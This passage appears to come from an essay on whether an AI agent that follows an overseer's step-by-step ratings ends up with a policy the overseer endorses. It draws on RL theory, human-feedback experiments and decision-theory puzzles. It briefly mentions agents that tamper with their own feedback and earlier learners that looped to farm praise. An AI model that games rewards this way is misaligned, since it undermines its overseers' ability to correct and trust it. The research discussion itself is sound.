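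| Total, with the best continuation | 5 | 10 | Open |

An overseer who expects the agent to go Right ends up with Safe, which brings 5, although 10 was available. An overseer who expects Left ends up with Open, which brings 10 if the agent goes Left and 0 if it goes Right. An overseer who gives Left a probability of p should rate Open at 10p and prefer it to Safe when p is above one half.

Assuming the best continuation means expecting the agent to go Left, whatever the agent is like. This is harmless if the agent also follows the overseer's rating at the next choice, because the overseer rates Left above Right. The assumption goes wrong if the agent predicts that later rating badly, lacks the skill to go Left, or answers to somebody else by then.

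How an agent should use the ratings depends on what they measure. If they measure immediate benefit, the agent should add them up along each path. It then finds 0 + 10 for Open and Left against 5 for Safe, and picks the better path. An agent that always takes the highest-rated action would end up with Safe. If the ratings measure total benefit, the agent should take the highest-rated action and not add them up, because each rating already includes what comes later. If Safe were worth 15, an agent that added totals would count 10 + 10 = 20 for Open and Left, and would give up 15 to get 10.

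### Value and advantage

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical scores for its behaviour, has names for these quantities. Researchers usually define them in a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some context, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number for the immediate benefit. It then moves to a new context, with odds that depend only on the current context and the action. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, give the standard definitions. For a policy π, a context c and an action a:

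- V(π, c), the value, is what following π from c onward is worth, as before, with total reward as the utility.
- Q(π, c, a), the action value, is the expected total if the agent takes a in c and follows π after that.
- A(π, c, a) = Q(π, c, a) − V(π, c), the advantage, is what the agent gains by taking a once instead of doing what π does.

To make later rewards count for less, the reward at step t can be multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

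The policy "Safe, and Right if ever behind the door" has a value of 5 at the start. Open has an action value of 0 there, because the policy would then choose Right, so Open's advantage is −5. Behind the door, the policy's value is 0 and Left has an advantage of 10.

The same actions have different advantages when measured against the best policy, π\*. V(π\*, start) is 10, so Safe has an advantage of −5 and Open has an advantage of 0. Behind the door, Left has an advantage of 0 and Right has −10. No action can have a positive advantage over the best policy, because taking it would then improve on that policy.

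### What a new policy gains over an old one

An overseer who rates steps but cares about whole policies needs some way to get from one to the other. The performance difference lemma provides it. If π is the old policy, π′ the new one and c₀ the starting context, then

V(π′, c₀) − V(π, c₀) = E[ A(π, c₀, a₀) + A(π, c₁, a₁) + A(π, c₂, a₂) + … ]

where the expectation E runs over the paths that the new policy takes. Every advantage on the right compares an action with the old policy. Sham Kakade and John Langford stated the lemma in 2002, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) lists theirs among the first statements of it.

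The proof takes three steps. Assume for now that every path ends after finitely many actions.

1. Let the agent follow π′, and let rₜ be its reward at step t. By the definition of Q, the expected value of A(π, cₜ, aₜ) is the expected value of rₜ + V(π, cₜ₊₁) − V(π, cₜ).
2. Add these up along the path. Each V(π, cₜ₊₁) comes in with a plus sign at step t and with a minus sign at step t + 1, so the two cancel. Only −V(π, c₀) survives, along with the value at the very end, which is zero because nothing follows.
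3. The sum is therefore the expected total of the rewards minus V(π, c₀). Since the agent was following π′, that total is V(π′, c₀).

For paths that never end, *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the same argument with a discount factor below 1. Step t is weighted by γᵗ, and the leftover term at the far end shrinks to zero.

In the door example, let the old policy be "Safe, and Right if behind the door" and the new one "Open, then Left". On the new policy's path, Open has an advantage of −5 and Left has an advantage of 10, which add up to the gain of 5, from 5 to 10. An overseer who vetoed every step with a negative advantage would block this improvement by rejecting Open.

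The cancelling in step 2 works for any function V, even one that isn't the value of a real policy. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves the lemma in this general form, so V could be an overseer's mistaken forecast. Suppose the overseer expects 10 at the start and 10 behind the door, and the agent opens the door and goes right. Open contributes 0 + 10 − 10 = 0, so it looks faultless to the overseer. Right contributes 0 + 0 − 10 = −10, which is the agent's entire shortfall from the forecast.

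### Following the ratings once, and then again

Suppose the overseer accurately rates every action by Q(π, c, a), where π is the agent's current policy. The agent then switches to the highest-rated action in every context at once, keeping its old action where that ties for highest. The overseer rated each action on the assumption that the agent would follow the old policy afterward, which is no longer true after the switch, so it may seem that switching could backfire.

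The lemma shows that the new policy is worth at least as much as π from every context. The highest-rated action in a context is at least as good as what π does there, so its advantage is zero or more. Every term in the sum is therefore zero or more, whichever contexts the new policy reaches. This guarantee depends on accurate ratings. If each rating can be off by up to e, the chosen action's advantage may be as low as −2e, and the new policy may lose as much as 2eT over T steps.

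One round of this need not reach the best policy, as the door example shows.

| Policy the overseer assumes | Q of Safe | Q of Open | Q of Left | Q of Right | Policy after following the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Right if behind the door | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Safe, Left if behind the door |
| Safe, Left if behind the door | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Open, then Left |
| Open, then Left | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | No change |

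After the first round, the agent still takes Safe and gets 5. Only its plan for what to do behind the door has improved. The overseer has to notice that improvement and rate Open again before the agent will open the door. In a chain of twenty such choices, the effect of an improvement at the end can move back only one choice per round, so reaching the best policy could take twenty rounds. Backward induction avoids this delay by starting from the last choice.

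Repeating this process, which is called policy iteration, reaches the best policy if there are finitely many contexts and actions, and if paths end or γ is below 1. The agent changes its action in a context only if some action there has a positive advantage. Each round therefore either changes nothing or makes the policy strictly better from at least one context without making it worse from any other. This means the process never returns to an earlier policy after changing it, and it must stop because only finitely many policies pick one action per context. When it stops, no action has a positive advantage over the current policy. By the lemma, any other policy's gain over it is a sum of terms that are all zero or less, so no other policy is better.

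If the overseer rates actions by their best continuation, Q(π\*, c, a), the agent reaches the best policy in one round, because Safe gets 5, Open 10, Left 10 and Right 0 from the start. But the overseer must already know the best policy's value, and the agent must also follow the ratings at every later step. An overseer who rates by the agent's current behaviour doesn't need to know as much about what is possible, but needs to know more about what the agent actually does.

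### What people's ratings measure

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's feedback depends on what the learner already does. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train a virtual dog by rating each of its steps on a slider from −50 to 50. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two runs, some participants saw a bad dog that walked through the green squares, others an alright dog that took a detour, and others a good dog that took the shortest permitted path. In the third run, every dog took the detour.

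The first step of that third run was the same for everybody. Participants who had seen the bad dog rated it 9.8 on average, those who had seen the alright dog rated it −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog rated it −10.8. People rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the advantage over the learner's current policy is a good model of human feedback, but the fit is rather loose. When an alright dog repeats its detour, the advantage is zero, yet people punished it, and they did not punish the good dog significantly more when it got worse. The experiment is better evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy than that it equals the advantage.

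If feedback equals the advantage, a learner can use it directly to adjust its policy. MacGlashan and colleagues built the COACH algorithm on this idea and used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges when the feedback is exactly the advantage. Earlier systems that treated praise as reward to accumulate often learned to repeat the same actions in a loop to collect more of it. Advantage feedback discourages this because praise for an action fades to zero as the agent adopts it.

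Other researchers asked people to compare stretches of behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people between short paths of a delivery van on a grid. The participants had learned what the van earned or lost for reaching its destination, hitting a sheep or crossing various surfaces. Most earlier work had assumed that people favour the path with the larger sum of rewards. Knox and colleagues proposed that people favour the path with less regret, defined as the total by which its actions fall short of the best ones:

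regret = Σₜ [ V(π\*, cₜ) − Q(π\*, cₜ, aₜ) ]

Suppose each move has a reward of −1, and one van takes two steps toward its destination while another takes two steps away. Both paths sum to −2, but only the second has any regret. The regret model predicted people's choices better than the summed-reward model, though neither predicted them well. Their prediction errors were 0.57 and 0.62, and guessing blindly would give 0.69. The comparison tested the best continuation only against no continuation, so it doesn't show whether people imagine the best continuation or just a likely one.

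*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a follow-up by Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learning algorithm assumes summed reward. The algorithm learns an estimate of A(π\*, c, a) and treats it as a reward. This is harmless if the estimate is exact, because the best action in every context scores 0 and all others score less, so taking the highest-scoring action at each step works as well as maximizing the sum. But real estimates contain errors. If an action on a loop scores slightly above 0, an agent that maximizes the sum can gain by repeating the loop indefinitely. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend taking the highest-scoring action at each step. They tested this on synthetic preferences that followed the regret model, not on new human data.

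*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two scores for an action, which differ in the policy the rater assumes will follow it. Q(π\*, c, a) − V(π\*, c) assumes perfect play after the action, while Q(π, c, a) − V(π\*, c) assumes the policy that actually produced the behaviour. For an agent that will go right, Open scores 0 on the first measure and −10 on the second.

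They also show how confusing the two can mislead a learner. In their example, one state looks preferable because a good policy earns 20 from it, and another looks preferable because a poor policy earns 10 from it. A learner that assumes both results came from the best policy attributes the conflict to randomness in the environment. Cho and colleagues label each piece of behaviour with the policy that produced it, and report better learning on simulated robot tasks.

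Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, make a similar case for chains of reasoning. They argue that people judging a half-finished solution imagine how it will continue, and that imagining a worse ending can change which half-solution they prefer. They cite older psychological research on how people imagine outcomes and report better results from training language models on this assumption, though those results are only indirect evidence about what raters imagine. *SP3O* (2026) requires less of the rater, who has to understand how events unfold under the policy being judged but need not know the best policy.

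Designers can also influence which quantity people report. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, showed 39 people each path's summed reward and 43 people its regret, and gave another 42 neither number. Both displays made people's preferences agree more with the number shown, although nobody had told them to use it. That method works only if the designer already knows the rewards, so the researchers also tried teaching people to calculate one of the two quantities, with ten people in each group. This worked too when people gave their preferences in the task they had trained on, but only the training in summed reward carried over to a new task. The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a new task tired people out. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings but not in others.

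These results suggest that designers should tell raters which continuation to assume, then check that they are assuming it. This is harder for regret, because raters have to work out what the best behaviour would have been.

### Approval-optimal policies

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give a formal definition that fits Christiano's approval-directed agent closely. Let δ(c, a) be the human's approval of action a in context c, with a higher number for an action the human prefers. A policy is approval-optimal if it maximizes expected approval in every context:

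π ∈ argmax E[δ(c, a)], for every c

Approval in this sense already covers an action's long-term consequences, so the agent should take the highest-rated action at each step and ignore later ratings. A designer can implement this by using approval as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and setting the discount factor γ to 0. MONA, a later training method, also optimizes each step for its own score and relies on the overseer to consider long-term consequences.

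Uesato and colleagues assume that the user knows the environment well enough for this to maximize the true long-term reward as well. That assumption provides much of what is needed to get from local to global endorsement. But they don't specify which continuation δ assumes. If δ ranks actions by Q(π\*, c, a), every approval-optimal policy is a best policy. If δ ranks them by Q(π, c, a) for some fixed π, an approval-optimal policy is only one round of policy improvement beyond π. For example, an overseer who expects the agent to choose Right approves of Safe at the start and of Left behind the door. Both ratings are accurate for the policy the overseer expects, but an agent that follows them gets 5.

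Uesato and colleagues experimented mainly with agents that tamper with their own feedback, and used artificial approval that satisfied the assumption. Their experiments therefore don't show how often a human overseer would satisfy it.

### Rankings that no sum of scores can express

So far the rewards came first and the ranking of policies followed from them. An overseer might instead begin with views about whole policies and look for step scores that lead to the same ranking. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked when such scores exist. They considered scores that depend only on the latest step, which the agent adds up with a discount, and three kinds of task an overseer might have in mind:

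- a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score equally well and better than every other policy;
- an ordering of policies, which may rank some as great, some as good and some as terrible;
- an ordering of trajectories, the sequences of contexts and actions that the agent might go through.

For each kind, they proved that some task in some environment has no suitable scores. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the agent sees only its position. Any of four policies satisfies this task, but no scores rank exactly those four highest.

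A smaller case shows why. Suppose the agent always visits context 1 and then context 2, and goes left (L) or right (R) in each. The overseer wants it to go different ways in the two contexts, and doesn't mind which way comes first. The acceptable policies are LR and RL, and the unacceptable ones are LL and RR. Let r₁ and r₂ be the scores in the two contexts. Then:

V(LR) + V(RL) = r₁(L) + r₂(R) + r₁(R) + r₂(L)

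V(LL) + V(RR) = r₁(L) + r₂(L) + r₁(R) + r₂(R)

The right-hand sides contain the same four numbers, so the two sums are equal. But if both acceptable policies scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the first sum would be larger, so no scores can produce that ranking. Discounting doesn't change this, since it only multiplies r₁ and r₂ by fixed weights.

The overseer might object only to RR. By the same equation, if LL, LR and RL must all score the same, RR must score the same too. If the acceptable policies may score differently, the overseer can give 1 for left and 0 for right in each context. LL then gets 2, LR and RL get 1, and RR gets 0, so every acceptable policy beats the unacceptable one. Abel and colleagues treat this looser standard separately, and more tasks meet it.

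Tasks without suitable scores are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, for small environments that typically had four contexts and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable scores. The share with suitable scores fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also found efficient algorithms that produce suitable scores for a given task and environment, or determine that none exist. The designer must know the environment, though, because a task can have suitable scores in each of two environments but no single set of scores that works in both.

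An overseer often needs much less than a full ranking. To get LR, the overseer can give 1 for left in context 1 and 1 for right in context 2. These scores cannot show that RL would have been just as good, and the overseer must settle on LR before giving any of them. Rating each context separately against the agent's current policy doesn't solve this problem, because an overseer who sees LL would recommend right in both contexts and end up with RR.

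### Memory, several scores, and contexts the agent never reaches

Memory solves the problem of LR and RL. If context 2 includes a record of what the agent did in context 1, the overseer can give the action in context 2 a score of 1 if the agent goes the other way and 0 if it goes the same way.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and adds one condition to the usual ones for expected utility. Putting the same step in front of two possible futures must multiply the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step. The paper proves that suitable one-step rewards exist exactly when all these conditions hold. The original task broke the added condition because the overseer wants right after left and left after right. Changing the first step therefore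 reverses the preference between the two futures, and factors from 0 to 1 can't produce that reversal. The added condition is close to separability because it stops the past from reversing a preference about the future.

With complete memory, the added condition is unnecessary. The overseer can score each step by how much it raises u(h), the utility of the history h. The scores along a path then add up to the utility of the whole history minus that of an empty one. But this requires distinguishing a huge number of contexts. Twenty choices between two actions produce more than a million possible histories, and Bowling and colleagues note that a limited agent or observer may be unable to compute such rewards at all. Memory also doesn't help in the earlier example of the two offices, where an agent that hears good news never hears the bad news and so has no other choice to remember.

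An overseer can also use several scores at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, counts a policy as acceptable if its total on each score reaches a set minimum. Suppose the agent alternates between the two contexts forever, with γ = 0.9, and gets 1 each time it goes right. Its total is 0 if it never goes right, 10 if it always does, about 5.3 if it goes right only in context 1, and about 4.7 if only in context 2. Miura requires this total to be at least 2 and adds a second score, the negative of the first, whose total must be at least −8, which keeps the first total from exceeding 8. Of these four policies, only the two that go right in exactly one context pass both tests, and those are the two the overseer wants.

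Miura proves that this always works for policies that don't randomize, provided that no acceptable policy takes the same actions in the same contexts with the same frequencies as an unacceptable one. The number of scores needed never exceeds the number of unacceptable policies. But an unacceptable policy that randomizes can still pass. An agent that tosses a coin in every context has an expected total of 5 and passes both tests, yet it goes the same way in successive contexts half the time. Its average behaviour is an even blend of the two acceptable policies, and any set of minimum totals that admits both of those also admits the blend.

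With a minimum total, the general proof that good steps make a good plan may also no longer apply. Bowling and colleagues show that an overseer who maximizes one total while keeping another above a limit can violate independence, which the proof assumes.

Abel and colleagues' other simple counterexample involves a context the agent never reaches. The agent can stay in context 1 forever, and the overseer accepts only the policy that stays there and would take a particular action in context 2. No scores can distinguish this policy from one that stays in context 1 but would act differently in context 2, because both collect the same rewards.

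Bowling and colleagues reply that this isn't a preference about outcomes, because the two policies produce identical histories and, on their account, an overseer must therefore rank them equally. But as with the sensor failure earlier, the overseer may doubt that context 2 is impossible. If the overseer gives it a small positive probability, the two policies can receive different scores. Ratings of single actions don't need that probability, because Uesato and colleagues' definition requires the best-rated action in every context, including those the agent never expects to see.

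## Small steps that are each acceptable and add up to a bad result

Accurate scores for single actions can lead an agent to the best policy when the overseer has a consistent ranking of outcomes. But real overseers may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, overlook small differences, or be unable to compare two options. They can then approve of every step and still reject the final result.

### Money pumps

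An overseer with circular preferences is open to a money pump, as Hugh was when he paid to get back the option he started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a numerical example in which Alex prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A. He owns computer C and has $100. A dealer offers him B for C, then A for B, then C for A, charging a dollar each time. After three trades that he wanted to make, Alex has his original computer and $97, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

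If Alex had known which offers were coming, he could have used backward induction. He would swap A for C at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave him with C and $97. Refusing the second would leave him with B and $99, which he prefers. He would therefore have accepted the first offer and refused the second. He would have paid a dollar for a computer he likes better, so he would not have lost out.

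Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, agrees that foresight blocks this version and constructs another that works even against an agent with foresight. Suppose Alex owns computer A and knows that the dealer will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as Alex accepts one.

1. Alex can pay a dollar and keep A.
2. If he refuses, he can swap A for B.
3. If he refuses again, he can swap A for C. If he refuses this too, he keeps A and all his money.

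Alex knows about every offer in advance, so he reasons backward from the last. At the third offer, he would take C, which he prefers to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A minus a dollar and B. He prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so he pays a dollar to keep a computer that he could have kept for nothing.

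Critics of backward induction often object that someone who has just chosen irrationally has little reason to expect their next choice to be rational. Gustafsson's design avoids this problem because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the sequence. Alex needs to trust his later choices only at points he could reach without a mistake. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the victim pays more than a million dollars.

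One defence of Alex is that he can't make his later self refuse the swaps, so paying a dollar at the start is sensible. Gustafsson accepts that the payment looks rational given Alex's preferences, but he blames those preferences because they are why Alex's later self wouldn't refuse. Another defence is to describe the outcome more fully, as Hammond does with counterexamples. Perhaps Alex ranks "A minus a dollar, when I could have had A for free" below B, and so refuses the first offer. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference, which he thinks it isn't here. His argument also assumes separability, which he defends against supporters of resolute choice.

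The dealer may not matter much, since Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that exploitation is only a sign of what is wrong with circular preferences. Whichever computer Alex has, he would rather have another, so no choice can satisfy him. An overseer who ranks whole policies in a circle has the same problem, so an agent looking for a globally endorsed policy will not find one.

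### The self-torturer

Alex's circular preferences look like a mistake he ought to correct, but *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes circular preferences that seem much more reasonable. A person wears an electric device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each setting raises the current so slightly that the wearer can't feel the difference from the one before, but the highest settings are excruciating. Once a week, the wearer can try all the settings and then choose whether to move up by one. Each move up pays $10,000, and the wearer can never permanently go back down.

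Since adjacent settings feel the same, the wearer prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000. But the wearer also prefers 0 to 1,000, because $10 million is not worth a life in agony. A wearer who acts on the weekly preference will end up at 1,000. Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position. One more bite of food gives us pleasure and makes no visible difference to our figure, but many extra bites together change it visibly.

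An overseer who considers each week alone will therefore endorse every increase. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, point out that a wearer who had to choose once among all the settings would never choose the last one. They also imagine an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets the earlier weeks, blames the pain on an accident and expects no further offers. The amnesiac seems reasonable at every step, even though the steps lead to agony, while the original self-torturer seems unreasonable because he remembers everything and knows what is coming. An overseer who sees only the current context is in much the same position as the amnesiac.

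### Whether some step must make things worse

Suppose each setting n has a fixed value v(n), which covers both money and pain. The changes from one setting to the next then add up to the change from the first setting to the last:

v(1,000) − v(0) = [v(1) − v(0)] + [v(2) − v(1)] + … + [v(1,000) − v(999)]

If setting 1,000 is worse than setting 0, the left side is negative, so at least one term on the right is negative too. This means at least one step up the dial makes the wearer worse off, even if the wearer can't feel the difference.

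*Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence* (Budolfson 2024) sets out standard choice theory's reply. An extra $10,000 is worth less to someone who already has millions, while each step adds roughly the same amount of pain. The money outweighs the added pain at first but not later, so there is a best setting in between. Economists reason the same way about how much pollution to allow. On this view, it is irrational to prefer the next setting every time.

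For example, suppose the money is worth 20√n after n steps and each step of pain subtracts 1, so that v(n) = 20√n − n.

| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Total | Effect of the next step up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +19 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 | −0.002 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 999 | 632 | 999 | −367 | −0.68 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,000 | −368 | none |

The best setting is 100. At setting 400 the wearer has lost everything gained, and at setting 1,000 the total is about −368. Yet no single step loses more than about 0.7.

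Suppose an overseer rejects only steps whose loss is large enough to notice. The result depends heavily on the smallest loss the overseer can notice.

| Smallest loss the overseer notices in one step | Setting at which the agent stops | Value there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 123 | 98.8 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 625 | −125 |
| 1 | 1,000 (no objection) | −368 |

An overseer who can't notice losses under 1 would never object, however many settings the dial had. Each step adds exactly 1 to the pain and brings money worth something, so the net loss is always less than 1. The overseer's underlying preferences are coherent, and accurate ratings would have stopped the agent at 100. The damage comes from 900 small rating errors, all in the same direction. The same overseer would do far better by checking the running total, because by setting 121 it has fallen 1 below its peak, which is enough to notice.

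How much such errors affect a real self-torturer depends on what the wearer can learn about the pain. In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), a reply to Quinn, Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest letting the wearer try the settings many times in different orders and describe each one. Since the two ends of the dial feel different, the wearer's descriptions must differ between some adjacent settings. For example, the wearer might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96%. This is evidence that the pain differs, and a rational wearer should take it into account. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the wearer may care only about how the pain feels now, and that describing two settings differently on other occasions does not show that they feel different now.

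### Andreou's alternative

The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou holds that the self-torturer's circular preferences can be rational. In her book *Choosing Well* (2023), which Budolfson discusses, she ranks categories of options as well as the options themselves. The wearer might consider some range of settings fantastic and the highest settings terrible. This ranking of categories isn't circular, even though the preferences between settings are. On Andreou's principle, it is irrational to choose from a lower category when a higher one is available. The wearer should therefore stop somewhere in the fantastic range, even though the next setting will always look better than the one chosen.

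This would also help an overseer whose preferences among policies are circular. No policy is best for them, but some may still be in the top category, and the agent could follow any of those.

Budolfson replies that standard theory can explain the categories too. If the value of the settings rises to a peak and then falls, the fantastic settings are those near the peak. But he also gives a case that poses a problem for the standard view. Suppose a technician starts the wearer exactly at the best setting and offers a single choice between staying there and moving up one step for $10,000. The wearer knows all of this. Many people would think it reasonable to take the money, since the extra pain is too slight to feel and $10,000 is a lot. If taking it is reasonable even when the wearer knows the step makes things worse, then preferring the next setting could be reasonable at every point on the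 dial.

Tenenbaum and Raffman give the example of Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he knows they will never offer another. His pain is already as bad as a self-torturer's would be at a setting where the self-torturer should stop. Even so, it seems permissible for Barry to take the money.

These examples are less damaging than they look. With the values above, moving from 100 to 101 loses about 0.002, and we surely can't distinguish so small a loss from a gain by intuition. At setting 900, the next step loses about 0.67, and it seems much less strange for someone in severe pain with $9 million to refuse another $10,000.

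Tenenbaum and Raffman's stronger reply is that the experimenter can keep raising the payments so that the money hardly loses its appeal. If no sum makes up for the pain at the top, the addition above still implies that some step is a bad bargain. A defender of standard theory must therefore accept that, however generous the payments, a rational person would at some step turn down a fortune to avoid a difference nobody can feel. Andreou avoids this conclusion but must explain how it can be rational to prefer something one knows to be worse.

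If Budolfson is right, an overseer who approves every step on the way to a bad result could solve the problem by rating single steps more accurately. If Andreou is right, the step-by-step preferences may have nothing wrong with them, and the agent also needs to judge where the steps lead.

Budolfson doubts that either view would help someone who wore the device. Nobody knows in advance what it is like to live with so much money and pain, so the wearer could not identify the best setting at the start or recognize it on reaching it. He advises raising the setting until one can tell that the best point has passed, and then stopping.

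### Small risks

Repeated risks raise a similar problem. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine that each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing a cancerous mutation, and that each gives the same pleasure. Many people would accept the risk of one cigarette but not the near certainty of cancer after decades of smoking. Under standard theory, the trade-off is the same every time, so a smoker with stable preferences should either always smoke or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this implausible, since it seems rational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.

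Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An overseer who maximizes expected utility and approves each action because its benefit outweighs its risk should also approve the whole series, because the benefits add up too. An overseer who approves each action but rejects the series either misjudges the small risks or does not value risk as expected utility theory requires.

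### Options that the overseer cannot rank

Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kay, who can't rank a six-day beach holiday with her children against a two-month painting course. If the two were equally good, a seventh day at the beach would make the holiday better than the course, but Kay still can't rank them.

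Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, uses the story of Abraham to show how reasonable steps can lead to a bad result. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him there. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain and, when he reaches the foot of it, just as reasonably turn back. But by then he has badly damaged his son's trust in him, so he would have done better to stay at home.

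The three outcomes compare as follows:

- Staying at home is better than turning back.
- Neither staying at home nor the sacrifice is better than the other.
- Neither turning back nor the sacrifice is better than the other.

Huntley and Troffaes's example with X, Y and Z has the same structure. An overseer who can't rank two options does not rate either at least as high as the other, so local endorsement has to mean only that the overseer rates no alternative higher than the chosen action. In that weaker sense, the overseer endorses setting out and later endorses turning back, but rejects the plan of doing both.

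Abraham's preferences allow him to take a loss but, unlike Alex's, don't require it. A further rule about how to choose between unranked options might therefore be enough to prevent the loss.

### Keeping to plans and remembering refusals

The philosopher Michael Bratman bases such a rule on the nature of planning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that rationality favours keeping to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. If Abraham plans to go through with the sacrifice, being unable to rank his options at the mountain is no reason to change his mind.

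For the self-torturer, Bratman adds a condition about regret. Suppose the wearer plans to stop at setting 25 but, on reaching it, wants to go one further. Bratman has the wearer ask what would follow from abandoning the plan. If wanting one more step is enough to make the wearer abandon the plan now, it will be enough next week too, and the wearer will end up at 1,000 and regret it. The wearer should therefore stop at 25.

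Tenenbaum and Raffman question this prediction. A rational person has good reason to stop well before 1,000, with or without a plan. If the wearer stops at 26 instead, with more money and no noticeable extra pain, that doesn't seem irrational. Their objection seems right for someone who can be trusted to stop later. It is weaker for an agent that only follows the overseer's rating of the next step, since the overseer will rate the next step at 26 just as it did before.

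Broome denies that an intention gives a person a reason to act. If it did, people could justify an unjustified action just by deciding to do it. He thinks intentions constrain us because our attitudes have to be consistent with one another.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) proposes a rule that does not require a plan. An agent that has turned down an option should never later choose anything it likes less. Once Abraham has turned down staying at home, the rule forbids him from turning back, because turning back is worse than staying. The paper replies to a common claim in AI safety that a capable agent must act as if it maximized expected utility, or it will pursue plans that are worse than others it could have followed.

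He argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and reasons backward. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C.

1. The rule excludes B only if B is worse than A.
2. The agent then has to take C, which goes against its preferences only if C is worse than B.
3. By transitivity, C is then also worse than A.
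4. Both remaining options are therefore worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A in the first place.

Without transitivity, the argument fails at step 3. The rule would still protect Alex in Gustafsson's version of the money pump. By the third offer he has turned down B, so the rule stops him from taking C, and he keeps A. Knowing this, he refuses all three offers and pays nothing. But at the third offer he has to act against his preference for C over A.

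*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a similar rule for whole plans. Among the plans that are acceptable now, the agent picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier point. Petersen proves that an agent whose preferences are incomplete but not circular can use this rule to avoid plans that are worse than another available plan, even when chance events intervene.

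One worry is that the rule gradually fills in the gaps in the agent's preferences, because after Abraham has set out, he behaves just like someone who prefers the sacrifice. Petersen answers that both plans were acceptable at the start and Abraham is only carrying out the one he picked. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the gaps then get filled in at the first step. The gaps matter because Thornley has proposed using them to build an AI system that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button.

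Both Bratman's view and the rule about refused options make the right action depend on the past. Suppose soldiers had carried Abraham to the mountain, so that he made no plan and never had the chance to stay at home. He would then be free to turn back or to go on. If he walked there by choice, then on both views he has to go on, although he faces the same two options. This violates separability. It is also alarming, because setting out commits Abraham to killing his son even though he never judged that to be the better option.

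An overseer who hears only that Abraham is at the foot of the mountain can't tell which of these cases applies. As with the agent that had to go different ways in two successive contexts, the remedy is to include the relevant history in the context, in this case the plan the agent adopted or the options it turned down.

### Projects in which no single step is necessary

Tenenbaum and Raffman trace the self-torturer's trouble to what they call vague projects, which have no definite point of completion. Their main example is writing a book. Finishing it takes many moments of work, but the author could skip any one of them and still finish. At many of those moments, the author would rather do something else, such as read another newspaper article. Yet an author who always gave in to that preference would never finish, and would rather work at every one of those moments than have no book.

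They compare this with buying milk on the way home. If there are seven shops on the route, you can pass any of the first six, but if you pass all six you must stop at the seventh. A book has no such last chance, so you can let any moment go by, just as you can pass any of the first six shops.

Tenenbaum and Raffman propose judging the project as a whole. To be rational, the author must do enough work to produce an acceptable book, but need not work at any particular moment. The author may rationally work at any moment, even when they would rather read the newspaper. An author who always reads instead acts irrationally over the whole period, although no single moment of reading is irrational. The author doesn't need a fixed schedule or the resolve to keep to one. Tenenbaum and Raffman point out that people often take a break from an important memo to browse the web and stop in time to finish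 it.

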